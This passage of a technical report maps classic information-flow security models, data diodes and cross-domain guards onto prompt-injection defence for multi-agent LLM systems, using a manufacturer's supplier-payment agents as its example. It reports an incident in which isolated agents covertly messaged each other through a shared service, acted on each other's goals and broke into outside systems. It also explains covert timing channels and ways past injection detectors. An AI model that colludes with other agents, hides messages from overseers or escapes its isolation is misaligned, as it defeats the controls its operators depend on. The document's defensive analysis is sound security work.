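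The company wants web research to influence which supplier it buys from but not which account it pays. A label on a whole agent is too coarse to make that distinction. One remedy is to split the analyst's job between two agents. An adviser, labelled private and untrusted, reads both the records and the web and writes its comparison for a human buyer. A separate ordering agent reads only the records. When the buyer acts on the comparison, they deliberately let untrusted information affect a trusted action, which is an exception to the rule.

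Under Bell–LaPadula, outgoing messages need exceptions too. Suppliers are outsiders, so the payment agent may not email them even to confirm that their invoices have been paid. Useful systems need exceptions in both directions, and the protection then depends on how carefully designers control those exceptions.

### Noninterference

Bell–LaPadula and Biba restrict individual reads and writes. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, the result such restrictions are meant to achieve. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory began, one domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

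The formal version, as in the lecture slides of Purdue University's *Noninterference*, compares two runs of a system. Let G and G′ be groups of users, and let w be any sequence of commands. P_G(w) is the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with G′ if, for every w and every user g′ in G′,

output(w, g′) = output(P_G(w), g′).

To protect the manufacturer's secrets, G would be the analyst and payment agents, and G′ would be the outside world. Outsiders should see exactly what they would have seen if those agents had done nothing. To protect payments, G would be the people who write web pages, and G′ would be the bank. The bank should receive the same instructions even if every page were deleted from the run.

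Noninterference covers leaks that a rule about files can miss. If the analyst agent fills a shared disk and the research agent gets an error, the research agent has learned something about the analyst's activity without opening a private file. Cristiá and Rossi report that security researchers have agreed since about 2000 that noninterference improves on Bell–LaPadula.

Noninterference is difficult to establish for agents. Replaying a run without the web pages could reveal interference, but replays cannot cover every sequence of commands. The 1982 definition also assumes that the same commands always produce the same output. A language model that picks its words partly at random would need a version that compares probabilities. Noninterference also treats every influence as interference, even when the influence is wanted. A company that wants web prices to affect its orders does not want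 complete noninterference between the web and its payments.

### Clark–Wilson: controlling changes instead of reading

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that military models neglected businesses' main concern, preventing fraud and error. Businesses do this largely by restricting how anyone may change the books. A bookkeeper records a transaction that debits one account and credits another, instead of simply typing in a new balance, so that the totals still agree.

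In the Clark-Wilson model, data whose integrity matters are called constrained data items, and users may change them only through certified procedures. Certifying a procedure means establishing that if the data are valid when it starts, they will be valid when it finishes. Other procedures check whether the data are currently valid, for instance whether a ledger balances. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. The system also logs enough to reconstruct every change.

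The model also requires separation of duty, which means dividing a sensitive operation among different people. In purchasing, one employee might authorise the order, another record the delivery and a third approve the payment, so several of them would have to cooperate to commit fraud.

Everything else is unconstrained data, including whatever a user types. A certified procedure may accept unconstrained data, but for every possible input it must either make a valid change or reject the input.

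The manufacturer could treat its supplier records, orders and payment ledger as constrained, and everything a model writes as unconstrained. A procedure for paying invoices would accept only an invoice number. It would check that a matching order and delivery exist and that nobody has paid the invoice yet, then read the account number from the supplier record. A web page might cause the payment agent to run the procedure, but it could not supply a different account because the procedure has no input for one. Changing a supplier's account would need a separate procedure, which might hold the change until an employee had phoned the supplier on the number already on file, and that call would stop the false bank notice.

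Clark–Wilson looks more practical than strict Biba for agents that have to act on untrusted input. Biba protects payments by preventing the analyst agent from reading the web, while Clark–Wilson lets it read the web and controls what its output can change. An attacker could still cause a valid but unwanted change, such as paying a genuine invoice early or buying from a worse supplier. The supplier records could also leak, so the company would need a confidentiality rule too.

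The main objection is that someone has to write and certify the procedures. This is manageable when the input is an invoice number, but much harder when the task is to reply sensibly to whatever a supplier writes, because nobody can list the valid replies. Companies often use agents for work that nobody has reduced to a procedure. A language model could write the code, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a valid change.

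Separation of duty is also weaker between agents than between employees. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same report may both be misled by the same sentence, without colluding. Requiring two approvals gives more protection when the approvers work from different evidence or when one of them is a person.

Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop organised with the US National Bureau of Standards. In the workshop report, the bureau proposed continuing the effort to define an integrity policy, which suggests the subject was still unsettled.

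### A test of authorisation outside the model

Safin and colleagues tested a simple control of this general kind in September 2026. In their system, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator decides whether to approve the task, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database of email records. A Supervisor, written in ordinary code, passes control from one to the next. The Researcher and Validator both used the model gemma4:31b. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition.

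The Executor could make two checks before acting, neither of which involved a language model. The first required a signed approval valid for a single use on a single task. The second used a separate policy that listed the permitted actions and the data each could access.

In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the system's signing key. Every unsafe action went ahead when the signature and policy checks were both off, and none did when both were on. In a smaller comparison using one seed, the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the signature check alone stopped none because the attacker could sign anything.

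Safin and colleagues also report a "judgment bypass rate", the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the Validator's review was skipped or overcome. It was 100 per cent in this attack, even when no unsafe action went ahead. The measure is useful because a system that reports only its final actions would look safe even while an attacker controlled its reviewer. The researchers had removed the Validator's model from the process, so the 100 per cent figure is not a finding about models.

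The initial policy came from the same labels that Safin and colleagues used to score the tasks, so its perfect result shows only that the Executor enforced the policy. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use those labels, and again no unsafe action went ahead. However, the same team wrote both the list and the tasks.

The other attack put a fabricated approval into a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator rejected every unsafe task even with the Executor's checks off, so this attack did not really test those checks. With the checks on, the fabricated approval also led the Validator to block 49 per cent of the safe tasks.

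To reduce these false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model that deleted claims of prior approval before the Validator read the text. False alarms fell from 49 to 7 per cent. The Validator now approved 4 per cent of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the Executor's checks stopped all of those it approved. They do not regard the Observer as a security control. The planted claim was blatant, and a subtler one might get past the Observer.

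The result supports putting the final decision in ordinary code, but this policy checked only the type of action and the data involved, which is less than a Clark–Wilson procedure would check. A similar policy for the manufacturer would allow an open invoice to be paid to a false account number unless it also checked the number against a record that web text could not have changed.

### Why enclawed puts confidentiality first

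In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) chose Bell–LaPadula as the first set of formal rules to implement in a hardened version of OpenClaw for regulated organisations such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors. Each label has a numerical rank, a set of compartments and a set of restrictions on release. An organisation can name the ranks itself, so the same code handles patient data and government secrets.

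Metere's main reason is that the regulations these organisations face concern disclosure above all. The other reasons are largely practical. Comparing ranks and compartments is simple enough to verify formally, the ranks match categories that organisations already use, and the host program enforces the rule, so add-on modules cannot override it. Metere leaves Biba as "future work", arguing that it does not restrict disclosure and that a developer can add it later as a separate set of labels without changing the existing ones.

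The choice suits the setting Metere has in mind, where one user works inside a closed network, the models run locally and nothing goes out to the public internet. Enforcing confidentiality also limits some of the harm from injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction still cannot write private data to a public place. But documents inside a closed network can contain planted instructions too, and Bell–LaPadula does not stop them from causing harmful actions there. For that, enclawed has other controls, including human approval queues and a filter that Metere describes as a deliberately thin layer of keywords and patterns. The manufacturer's payment agent would need an integrity rule from the start.

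Metere also considered Clark–Wilson and called it "overengineered for chat-mediated AI", because each application has to define its own checks for valid data. Clark–Wilson did inspire a feature of enclawed that can undo an agent's recent actions. The criticism is reasonable for a general assistant that handles many kinds of task. But a payment agent repeats a few kinds of task, so a company might need only a handful of procedures to cover them.

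## One-way channels and what they let through

Bell–LaPadula and Biba each forbid information from flowing in one direction. Software can enforce this rule, but only until an attacker takes over the software. A data diode enforces it in hardware, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send anything back through it.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end, while a data diode has a working transmitter at only one end. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one from about $70 of network parts. They ran a fibre from the sending device to the receiving device and covered the receiving device's transmit port with electrical tape. Network equipment normally won't send data until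 it receives a signal from the other end, so they used an optical splitter to feed some of the sender's own light back to it.

Most network software relies on replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email, sends a packet of data again if the receiver does not acknowledge it. Acknowledgements cannot travel back across a diode, so software there uses a protocol such as UDP, which sends packets without waiting for an answer. Programs on both sides may still need their usual two-way protocols, so designers put a proxy at each end. The sending proxy holds a normal exchange with the local program and passes only the content across. The receiving proxy then starts a new exchange with the program on its side. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a protocol break. It also protects the high side from attacks that rely on malformed network traffic, because the original traffic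 stops at the proxy.

The receiver cannot ask the sender to resend a lost packet. To measure how much this matters, Story and den Besten sent a gigabit of random data 10,000 times with each program and setting. With netcat, a basic tool with no protection against loss, 93.89 per cent of transfers arrived intact. Tests with their own simple program showed that nearly all losses happened because the receiving program read its packets too slowly, and that packets tended to be lost in clusters.

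A sender can add redundancy instead of resending lost packets. Story and den Besten's program pydiode sends each block of 100 packets twice, so a cluster of losses in one copy does no harm if the other copy arrives. Another program, lidi, adds error-correcting data that the receiver can use to rebuild missing packets. Its default of 2 per cent extra data was not enough, but with 50 per cent extra every transfer succeeded.

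The sender on a one-way channel never learns whether a transfer worked. The program pydiode sends a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage, but the receiver has no way to report it. In one trial of another program, the receiver apparently missed the first packet and waited for hours until the researchers ran the sender again.

A diode guarantees that nothing returns by that link, but not that the data arrived or is safe to read. A planted instruction crosses as easily as legitimate data, which is one reason the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a diode with no further checks does not amount to cross-domain security.

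### One security property for each direction

Military and intelligence agencies use diodes mainly to protect confidentiality. The diodes let data flow from a less classified network to a more classified one, so that secrets cannot flow back. Nuclear power plants use them to protect integrity. A plant can send its readings out through a diode while nobody outside can send commands in.

The manufacturer could put a diode between its research agent and its analyst agent that lets messages pass only to the analyst. Market reports would still arrive, but the analyst agent could no longer leak a confidential price by asking the research agent to find a vendor who can beat it, even if a web page persuaded it to try. The false bank notice would still get through, because it is part of a report.

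A diode cannot help once that notice is in the analyst's context. Pirch and colleagues point out that language models have no widely adopted equivalent of data execution prevention, which stops a processor from running anything stored in memory marked as data.

If the company reversed the diode, the analyst agent could send the research agent a list of parts to look for, and no web text could reach the analyst over that link. But the analyst could also send contract prices, by mistake or because something else had compromised it. The research agent also couldn't send its findings back, so this arrangement suits publishing a list better than asking a question.

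| Link | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Diode from the research agent (low) to the analyst agent (high) | Supplier records going down to the research agent | Planted instructions going up to the analyst agent |
| Diode from the analyst agent (high) to the research agent (low) | Planted instructions going up to the analyst agent | Supplier records going down to the research agent |
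| One diode in each direction | Neither harm | Both harms |

Governments require the last arrangement, even though direction alone gives each link only one property. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), part of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires two-way gateways between classified and less classified networks to have separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode and physically separate equipment.

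Because the two flows are separate, software can check the upward path for malicious content and the downward path for secrets, with no reply traffic bypassing either check. The protection then comes from those checks, which are easier to do when the messages are simple. GCSB says such gateways generally carry only highly structured formal messages, but the manufacturer's agents send each other prose.

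### An agent that can receive but not send

A diode pointing towards the high side protects secrets only if the high side has no other exit. The manufacturer's payment agent is on the high side and can send email, so contract prices could leave that way without passing back through the diode. The Australian Signals Directorate asks designers to look for these "cascaded connections", which are other links into or out of the connected domains.

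The company could instead move the analyst agent and the supplier records to a machine with only two connections, the incoming diode and a screen that a human buyer reads. An injected instruction might still control everything on that screen, for example by making the agent rank the attacker's firm first, invent a delivery problem at a rival or repeat the false bank notice. But the agent could not send the attacker any prices, even if the attacker controlled it completely.

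The attacker would also lose most of the feedback that makes adaptive attacks effective, because nobody outside would find out directly whether an injection had worked. However, Guo and colleagues found that injections developed against one model sometimes work on another, so an attacker could practise on a similar agent elsewhere. The company's public behaviour may also provide some feedback, since an attacker whose firm receives an order can guess that the injection affected the ranking.

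The buyer could still believe a corrupted comparison. If the company fixed the analyst agent's steps before the agent read any web text, the text could not change those steps, but it could still supply false figures. The buyer therefore needs a way to check important claims without going through the research agent.

### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Many senders need to know whether a message has arrived so that they can delete their copy or resend it. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the problem this creates when a low-security system sends messages to a high-security one. Messages may disappear unnoticed if the high side doesn't acknowledge them, but acknowledgements give it a way to signal to the low side.

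When Kang and Moskowitz were working at the US Naval Research Laboratory, existing systems avoided acknowledgements in two ways. In a "blind write-up", the low side writes a message into the high side's memory and gets no confirmation that anyone has read it. A diode works in much the same way. In a "read-down", the high side fetches messages from the low side's memory, but the low side can't tell when it is safe to delete them. If the high program crashes, the low program may go on deleting messages that the high program hasn't read.

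An acknowledgement can leak information even if its wording never changes, because a hostile program on the high side can control its timing. The program first stops accepting messages until the buffer between the two sides is full. After that, the low side cannot get an acknowledgement until the high side removes a message. A short wait can stand for 0 and a wait twice as long for 1, so an accomplice on the low side can read a secret by timing the acknowledgements.

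This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. If the short wait lasts θ seconds, Kang and Moskowitz's formula gives a capacity of

C = (1/θ) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/θ bits per second.

Using more than two lengths of wait raises the limit towards 1/θ.

Their remedy, the Pump, is a trusted device between the two sides, with a buffer that holds n messages. When a message arrives from the low side, the Pump stores it and sends the acknowledgement itself. It then keeps trying to deliver the message to the high side until the high side acknowledges it. The low side gets reliable delivery, and while the buffer has room, the Pump can acknowledge messages without waiting for the high side.

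A hostile program could still try to fill the buffer. The Pump makes this difficult by keeping a moving average of the high side's recent response times and adding random delays to its own acknowledgements so that they take about as long on average. The low side then sends messages about as fast as the high side accepts them, and the buffer seldom fills. Honest users lose almost no speed because the high side's pace already limited them.

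The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum value. With a uniform distribution, a hostile program could wait longer than the maximum random delay, which would reveal to its accomplice that the wait was deliberate.

Let O be the fixed time that an acknowledgement takes when nothing holds it up. In the worst case, the covert channel's capacity is at most

1/O without the Pump's delays, and 1/(nO) with them.

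If an acknowledgement takes a millisecond, the limit without the delays is 1,000 bits per second. A buffer of 100 messages reduces the limit to 10 bits per second. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so it could still leak in a little over three seconds.

The bound also depends on the moving average covering at least about as many messages as the buffer holds. Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways a hostile program could signal. For the one in which the high side shifts the average, they gave a plausible argument instead of a full analysis.

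In the manufacturer's case, the research agent would learn from the Pump's acknowledgement only that the Pump had stored its report. It would not learn whether the analyst agent had understood the report, and the analyst agent could not use the acknowledgement to send back a question. The Pump also does not remove instructions planted in the report. A company that receives market reports every day can probably tolerate losing one occasionally, so a diode with redundant sending looks like the better choice. The Pump makes more sense where every message matters and a small leak is acceptable.

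### Side paths between agents

A diode restricts traffic only on its own cable. Story and den Besten's test computers were also joined by an ordinary two-way cable, which let the sender control the receiver during the experiments. Both computers were on the campus network as well. This setup was reasonable for measuring lost packets, but a compromised receiver could have sent data back over either connection.

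Software agents tend to have many such connections. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places where private data can appear: final answers, messages between agents, requests to tools, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. It reports measurements for three of these, from runs with a coordinator and worker agents. Private data that the task did not require appeared in messages between agents in 68.8 per cent of cases, in shared memory in 46.7 per cent and in final answers in 27.2 per cent.

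These figures come from models released in 2024. They also count needless sharing between agents in the same organisation, so they are not rates of theft. But they show why checking only the final answer is not enough. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

Shared memory can break a one-way rule without any agent sending a message. If the analyst agent saves a note about contract prices in a store that the research agent searches, the research agent may later find the note and use it in a web search. Logs create the same problem when a low-side agent can read records of high-side activity, perhaps because someone gave it access to help with debugging.

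Shared tools caused a serious failure in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in training and testing that were supposed to work separately but could all use an internal service for installing software. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had not exploited a vulnerability to communicate at that stage, because the credentials they shared for installing software also let them write files.

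OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, which erased the notes, but agents soon found another way to leave messages in it. Agents later exploited vulnerabilities to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents used the message board to share instructions as well as information, and some acted on goals that other agents had posted. A tool that two agents can both read from and write to is a two-way channel, so it can defeat a rule meant to protect confidentiality or integrity.

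Error messages can also leak secrets. If the analyst's software rejects a report and explains that a quoted price is above the contract price of 12.45, it sends the contract price to the low side. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that failed operations should give users no security-related feedback or other new information. This protects secrets but makes faults harder to fix, because the research agent cannot learn what was wrong with its report.

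Agents can also communicate through timing. If the research and analyst agents share a limit on requests to a model, the research agent may notice delays when the analyst is busy. A compromised analyst could create those delays deliberately to send a signal. Giving each agent its own limit would remove this channel, but any other resource they share could provide another.

People may reconnect the two sides with good intentions. The buyer might read the analyst agent's comparison, notice a missing figure and ask the research agent a follow-up question that includes a confidential price. Networks with no outside connection have long had the same problem, because staff carry files across on removable media. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that this bridges the gap these networks depend on.

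*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) explains that language models can also hide private information in messages that look ordinary. Inspecting permitted messages therefore cannot prove that nothing has leaked. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate expects a cross-domain solution to reduce the capacity of hidden channels in complex files, but not to eliminate them.

### Hardware diodes and software that omits the return path

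Many agent systems that look one-way on a diagram could still carry data back. For example, an orchestration program, which starts agents and passes messages between them, might copy the research agent's report to the analyst agent and never copy anything back. This prevents some accidental leaks and requires almost no extra work. But the program can reach both agents, and the network connections beneath it usually carry data both ways. A bug or a changed setting could open a return path, and an analyst agent that can run commands might make one itself.

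For the same reason, Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a data diode, even if it blocks all traffic in one direction. An attacker who exploits a software flaw can change a firewall's rules but cannot remove the tape from a transmit port.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a stronger software control for an agent that runs on an untrusted cloud model and acts by writing code. The agent's code can send a secret document to a separate, trusted model to be summarized, then save the summary in a secret file. A type checker, which examines how code uses each kind of value, rejects any code that would return the summary to the cloud model as plain text. The system shows the summary's text only to the user, through an output that the agent cannot read.

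This is more flexible than a diode because ordinary data can still travel both ways. But the protection depends on the type checker, the runtime and the data labels all being correct. A company might reasonably accept that risk for contract prices and still want a hardware diode for military secrets.

A hardware one-way channel is hard to combine with a cloud model, because the agent needs a two-way connection to send its context to the provider and receive a response. If the manufacturer's analyst agent used a cloud model, supplier records would leave the high side whenever a prompt included them, and the diode at the entrance would not stop them. To prevent this, the company would have to run the model on its own high-side machines, as Metere assumes for enclawed.

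### What agents lose without a return path

Agents often need to ask each other questions. The analyst agent may receive a price of 12.45 and need to know whether it is for one part or a box of ten, but it cannot ask across a diode. It also cannot correct the research agent when that agent misreads a page, so the same mistake may appear in every later report.

Redundancy works for lost packets because the designer knows what the receiver should have. Nobody can predict every question an analyst will ask, but the company can send more information than it expects to need. Each night, the research agent could send prices for every relevant part and vendor, along with the pages they came from. The analyst agent could then search this collection on its own machine without revealing which price it wanted to beat.

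This should work well for routine market data, but the analyst agent would read more text written by strangers and so be exposed to more possible prompt injections. Some of the answers would also be out of date by the time it looked for them.

If reports were numbered and sent on a fixed schedule, the analyst agent could notice when one failed to arrive. Somebody would still have to tell the research side. The message "report 31 is missing" reveals little by itself, but if a person writes it, the company has to make sure that person adds nothing confidential.

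Two designs from July 2026 allow replies but restrict the exchange. Strict labels can leave an agent unable to finish its work after it reads untrusted data. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent read such data in a separate branch, which can return only a result of limited shape. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives untrusted data to one agent and privileged tools to another, and compresses the information that passes between them. Both designs leave some risk in the returned message to keep the agents useful.

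A strict one-way link is most attractive when the receiver can finish its job with whatever arrives. The manufacturer's market comparison nearly meets this condition if a buyer can tolerate gaps and check the important figures. Paying suppliers doesn't meet it, because the payment agent has to both receive orders and send money out. A diode could control where those orders come from, but the company would still need to check their contents.

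## Content-inspection guards and natural language

Cross-domain systems use a guard to check contents. A good guard can make a file safe to open without identifying what was wrong with it. This works best when code can define exactly what a valid file looks like, which is hard to do for the prose that the manufacturer's agents exchange.

### A price list passes through a guard

Suppose a supplier emails the manufacturer a spreadsheet of prices, and the manufacturer wants a copy on the high side. The guard first ends the network connection, using the same protocol break as the proxies around a diode.

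Next, the guard identifies the file's type from its contents, because the sender chose the file's name and an extension such as ".xlsx" may be misleading. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand security manual, requires agencies with classified systems to list the file types they need and block the rest. The guard should unpack archives and run the same checks on everything inside, with limits on memory and disk space, because an attacker can build an archive that exhausts them as it unpacks. It should also decrypt encrypted files and block anything it cannot inspect.

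The guard then converts the file to a simpler format. An Excel spreadsheet might become a CSV file, which holds only text with commas between the values. CSV files can't store macros, which are small programs in a spreadsheet, so the conversion removes them. GCSB's other examples include turning slides into pictures and a PDF into plain text. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the converted file should carry the same business information as the original, but with different binary content and metadata.

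The guard can now verify the file against a schema, a precise description of valid data. It checks the syntax, for instance that every row has a part number and a price and that the price consists of digits. It also checks whatever meaning a rule can capture, such as that a certain bolt costs between one cent and ten dollars. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers the networks that control industrial machinery, recommends decoding any encoded value and checking the result. An encoded string may have the right length and still contain data the schema would reject.

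Verifying a file is itself risky, because the file may exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. The NCSC therefore expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side reads it. It regards a diode in each direction, with only software on the trusted side to process what arrives, as an "anti-pattern", a common design to avoid.

The last step is to build a new file from the verified data. Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, describes this for documents in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*. The software converts a document to simplified XML (a structured text format) and its images to standard bitmaps. A programmable chip verifies the result. Software on the far side then rebuilds a document that looks identical to the original, so the recipient never opens the file the sender made.

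The guard logs what passes through it and each decision it makes. Under GCSB's rules, a suspicious file stays blocked or in quarantine until a trusted reviewer other than the sender approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the channel to close if part of the guard fails, so that a crash cannot let unchecked data through.

Data sent to the low side needs different checks. A fixed-format message should have a field for its classification, which the guard compares with what the destination may receive. The guard may also search for "dirty words", terms that suggest classified material, or hold the message for a person to review. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and can get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. A buyer who has to approve every message between two agents would have the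 same difficulty if the messages were long or frequent.

### Known bad and known good

Antivirus software compares a file with signatures of known malware. This works against criminals who reuse their tools, but a foreign intelligence service can write new malware for a single target.

Converting and verifying the file, often called "transform and verify", does not require recognising the attack. The macro disappears from the price list whether or not anybody has seen it before, and a malformed row fails the check because it doesn't match the schema. Where this kind of neutralisation is possible, the Australian Signals Directorate considers it more effective than traditional detection. GCSB also ranks conversion above sanitisation, in which a filter removes the dangerous parts of a file and leaves the rest unchanged. A sanitiser has to find each dangerous part, so it shares some of the weakness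 of antivirus software. GCSB still recommends scanning with several antivirus engines as an additional layer.

The method removes features that some people need, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet converted to CSV. It also becomes less trustworthy as the data become more complex, because it is harder to be confident that the checks are right. A price list is close to ideal because a program can check each row separately, so a thousand rows are hardly more difficult to verify than ten.

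### The NCSC's 2026 guidance

The NCSC revised its cross-domain security advice in May 2026. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (NCSC, 2026) presents cross-domain security as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, not merely as "a single appliance which sits between two networks". It is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. It covers attackers who can find or buy exploits for vulnerabilities that have no fix yet, and who can chain several attacks together.

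According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC describes cross-domain security as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as the data move between zones of different trust. Identifying a file's type gives a little confidence, and converting the file and then verifying the result each add more. Designers start from the flows they need, such as imported documents, video calls or requests to services in another environment, and then choose functions to suit the threats to each flow.

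The NCSC previously published 13 security principles, each describing protection against one type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) explains that six new design principles now replace them for new architectures. The old principles will remain part of the agency's assurance scheme in the medium term, according to Digital Watch. The NCSC is also withdrawing its original design patterns for importing and exporting data, which new cross-domain patterns will replace over time.

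This change seems mainly to widen the scope, from two fixed patterns for moving files to whole systems that exchange many kinds of data. The agency has not abandoned transform and verify, though that method is closely associated with the import pattern. Its January 2026 guidance on industrial networks still calls for checks against known good structures and for verification in hardware.

The wider scope is welcome for agents because an exchange between two agents looks more like a series of service requests than a file import. The pipeline idea also gives a useful test for any proposed defence, which is how much a given stage should increase the company's confidence in a message.

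### What the stages establish about prose

The table applies this test to the supplier's price list and to the research agent's market report, which contains the false notice of a new bank account.

| Stage | Price list | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type | The file is a spreadsheet | The file is text |
| Transform | Plain values replace formulas and macros | Plain text replaces a formatted page, with the same sentences |
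| Verify syntax | Every price is a number | Every character is permitted and the report is not too long |
| Verify meaning | Every price is within its expected range | No available rule tells a true notice from a false one |
| Rebuild | A new spreadsheet holds only verified values | A new report holds the same false notice |

All the stages are still useful when applied to the report. They can remove malicious code from an attached file, and a length limit restricts how much text an attacker can send. But they give confidence that the file is safe for a computer to open, while the company is worried about what the analyst agent will do after reading it.

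GCSB's example of turning a PDF into plain text shows how much the two concerns differ. Plain text is a good format for converting a dangerous PDF because it has few features an exploit could use. An attack on a language model doesn't need those features. The notice about the supplier's bank account is a well-formed English sentence, and it could do the same damage in any format that preserves English sentences.

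Conversion does help against one trick that attackers sometimes use, hiding instructions from people in white text on a white page. Converting the page to plain text would show those words to a human reviewer, and converting it to an image would probably remove them. The analyst agent would still read any words that survived.

Having a language model paraphrase every report would imitate the guard's transformation step only in part. It could disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, such as a forged system marker, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve a planted instruction. The guard's conversion works on a macro because the macro is harmful only in a particular form, and the guard changes that form while keeping the meaning. A planted instruction is harmful because of its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase would still say that the supplier has a new account and give the number.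 The research agent's summary is already a paraphrase of this kind.

A paraphrase that shortens the message might omit the bank notice, but it might also omit a real notice that the supplier had stopped making a part. Deciding which to drop requires judgment about what the report is for and whom to believe, and the schema was valuable because it required no judgment.

Some designers respond by removing free text from messages altogether. Most of the others have gone back to looking for bad content, now using language models and other trained classifiers.

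### Detectors and models that delete instructions

The simplest equivalent of an antivirus scanner is a trained detector. Developers collect examples of injected and harmless text, train a classifier to tell them apart, and block or flag any text it classifies as injected. PIGuard is one such detector, and some of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past it.

Detectors also stop harmless text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, found that detectors tend to refuse too much when there is no attack, which noticeably reduces usefulness. At the manufacturer, the analyst agent could lose a whole market report because a detector flagged one sentence in it.

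DataFilter is a small language model that sits in front of the agent's main model. It receives the user's instruction and the untrusted data, then writes out the data again without any text it classifies as an injection. The main model receives only the cleaned version, so DataFilter can protect a commercial model that the provider doesn't let anyone alter.

Wang and colleagues observe that injections are generally commands, which are easy to recognise. Choosing which commands to delete is harder, because harmless data contain them too. One email in AgentDojo, for instance, lists somebody's tasks for the week, and a filter that removed every command would leave the agent with nothing to read. DataFilter therefore also needs the user's instruction. The researchers trained it on examples of clean and injected data, each paired with the correct output, to remove commands that were malicious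 or unrelated to the user's task.

They tested it on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, with two to six kinds of attack on each. They counted only the most successful attack on each benchmark, which is a stricter measure than an average. Attack success fell from over 40 per cent to 2.2 per cent, while the usefulness of the protected models fell by about 1 per cent. PromptArmor, a competing defence that uses a commercial model to find the injections, allowed 5.9 per cent of attacks and reduced usefulness by 4.1 per cent. Sandwich prompting, which repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted data, allowed 22.8 per cent of attacks.

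These are good results for something a developer can place in front of an existing agent. They cover attacks a person could write by hand, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or pretending that the original task is finished. The researchers left out attacks in which a program searches for effective wording, arguing that these are harder to mount against commercial models. They accept that the most sophisticated attacks may get past DataFilter.

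DataFilter resembles a guard that transforms a file but never verifies it. No later stage can confirm that the cleaned text is free of instructions, because that would require a reliable detector, and a company that had one wouldn't need the filter. The filter is also a language model reading an attacker's text, so the attacker may try to mislead it too. Misleading the filter is less dangerous than misleading the payment agent, because the filter has no tools and can only write text.

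Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's instruction but cannot change it. This assumption may not hold if the filter is applied to messages between agents. When the analyst agent tells the payment agent what to do, its message replaces the user's instruction, so the filter would check relevance against a message that the attacker may already have influenced through web text. Even when the filter screens what the analyst agent reads, there is little reason to expect it to remove a notice about a supplier's bank account, because the notice is relevant to keeping supplier records and contains no command.

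### ChannelGuard checks every handoff

Most filters inspect what enters a system from outside. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts a check wherever text passes from one component to another, which is closer to how cross-domain networks use guards. The system has a planner that divides the user's question, three workers that answer the parts using a tool and a shared memory, and a synthesizer that combines the answers. *ChannelGuard* checks the user's question, the planner's subtasks, tool results, anything read from memory, the workers' outputs and the combined answers.

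The check uses a list of 20 phrases typical of attacks. A small model turns each phrase and each sentence of the message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that text with similar meaning gets similar numbers. If e(s) is the embedding of a sentence s in the message t, and e(b) that of a phrase b on the list B, then

risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)), taken over all s in t and all b in B.

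The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. A single suspicious sentence is enough to give the whole message a high score, however much harmless text surrounds it. ChannelGuard blocks the message if the score is 0.60 or more, keeps only the first two sentences if it is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes the message unchanged if it is below 0.42. Each check takes about five milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rates the safety of every surviving worker output five times, which makes the complete system slower and more expensive than the checks alone.

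Hossain and colleagues ran 30 questions for each combination of attack and model, and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. The table gives success rates without and with ChannelGuard for the three models tested on all of these attacks.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's question | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
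| Instruction in a tool's output | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
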